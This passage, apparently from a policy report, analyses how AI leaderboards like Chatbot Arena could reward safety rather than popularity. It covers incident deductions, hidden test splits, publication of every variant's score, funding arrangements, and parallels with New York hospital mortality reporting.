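Deducting points for verified incidents would make a model's rank reflect the harm it causes. In the earlier example, a developer gained $1 million from five extra points and bore $400,000 of the expected harm. Each point was worth $200,000, so an expected deduction of three points would remove the remaining $600,000 profit. If investigators could trace only one in four such harms to a model, the deduction for each traced harm would have to be 12 points.

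Counting incidents fairly would be difficult. A model with 100 million users will have more incidents than an equally safe one with a million, so the operator would need to know how much people use each model and for what. Without that information, the deduction would resemble a raw death rate, which penalizes whoever handles the most difficult cases. The deduction would also give developers a reason to hide incidents they now disclose, much as some New York hospitals left deaths out of their reports. An operator could weaken that incentive by deducting less for incidents that developers report themselves.

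### Hidden tests and published variants

A safety floor or separate safety score means little if developers can train on the questions. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined 24 leaderboards in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. Ten of the 15 that scored models on benchmarks used public test data.

One proposal would divide each test into three parts. Developers would see a small part to learn what the questions look like, but would not be allowed to train on it. The operator would use a second, hidden part to detect developers who had trained on the first. The third part, containing most of the questions, would stay secret and determine the score. Trusted auditors would check these questions because the public couldn't.

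For rankings based on votes, Suri and colleagues suggest running two leaderboards. The official one would use prompts that the operator replaces often and count only votes from verified users, while the other would let people ask whatever they like. This makes it harder for developers to train for the official ranking, but it gives up some of Arena's main advantage, that its prompts come from people with real questions. The design also doesn't change what voters like, so a model that answers dangerous requests will still gain votes for doing so if the official set includes any.

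Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score. If it also published each variant's refusals and safety results, outsiders could see whether a developer had repeatedly chosen popular versions over safer ones. Customers and journalists could then ask why, which would make the practice less attractive to the developer.

Arena has a commercial reason to keep these tests private, since a full record would reveal its customers' unreleased work to their competitors. It could partly address this concern by delaying publication until after a model's release. Developers could avoid the rule by testing variants on their own users, as xAI did with Grok 4.1, but they wouldn't learn how each variant performs with Arena's voters.

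### Who pays for the ranking

Most of these designs need the operator's cooperation, and an operator that depends on developers for income, as Arena does, has reasons to refuse. If a safety floor would exclude a developer that spends $5 million a year on evaluations, the operator risks losing that money by adopting the floor. That risk can affect which rules the operator considers even if no developer asks for a better score.

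An operator could instead take its money from governments, companies that buy AI, or readers. Each developer could also pay a fixed fee into a fund controlled by a separate board, so that no operator would lose income by ranking a model badly. Both arrangements have drawbacks. A government might favour its own country's developers, and companies that buy AI might care little about harm to people who aren't their customers.

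Nobody appears to have tested whether changing who pays makes an AI ranking safer. New York's health department did not depend on hospitals for its income, yet doctors in the state reported avoiding patients, and hospitals still had reasons to overstate how ill their patients were. Financial independence makes it easier for an operator to choose a better measure but does not guarantee that it will.

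### Which designs have been tried

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The medical evidence concerns the closest equivalent, and much of it is indirect.

| Design | Use in AI rankings | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ranks | Used on Chatbot Arena in 2024, since dropped | Some reports flag only unusual results; effect on avoidance barely studied |
| Rankings by use | In use | None |
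| Readers' own weights | Prototype | None |
| Correction for warranted refusals | Proposed | Expert review in Massachusetts screened out ineligible cases |
| Harmful prompts kept out of the vote | Proposed; separate safety tests exist | New York's shock exclusion, the strongest evidence |
| Safety floor | Standard published, but not a condition of entry on Arena | High-mortality marks led to some improvement and some avoidance |
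| Safety results beside the rank | In use on some safety rankings | Little lasting effect on where patients went |
| Deductions for incidents | Proposed | Counting deaths is similar, and led to both improvement and avoidance |
| Hidden tests | In use on some leaderboards | None |
| Publication of every variant | Proposed | None |
| Operator not paid by developers | Some nonprofit and university rankings | State-run reports, never compared with paid ones |

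The designs already in use mostly leave the popularity vote unchanged. Excluding harmful prompts from the vote is better supported by evidence than the alternatives. Most of Arena's prompts are harmless, so users would lose little, and most models' scores would probably shift by only a point or so. Arena could therefore try the change with little disruption, though researchers would struggle to measure its effect.
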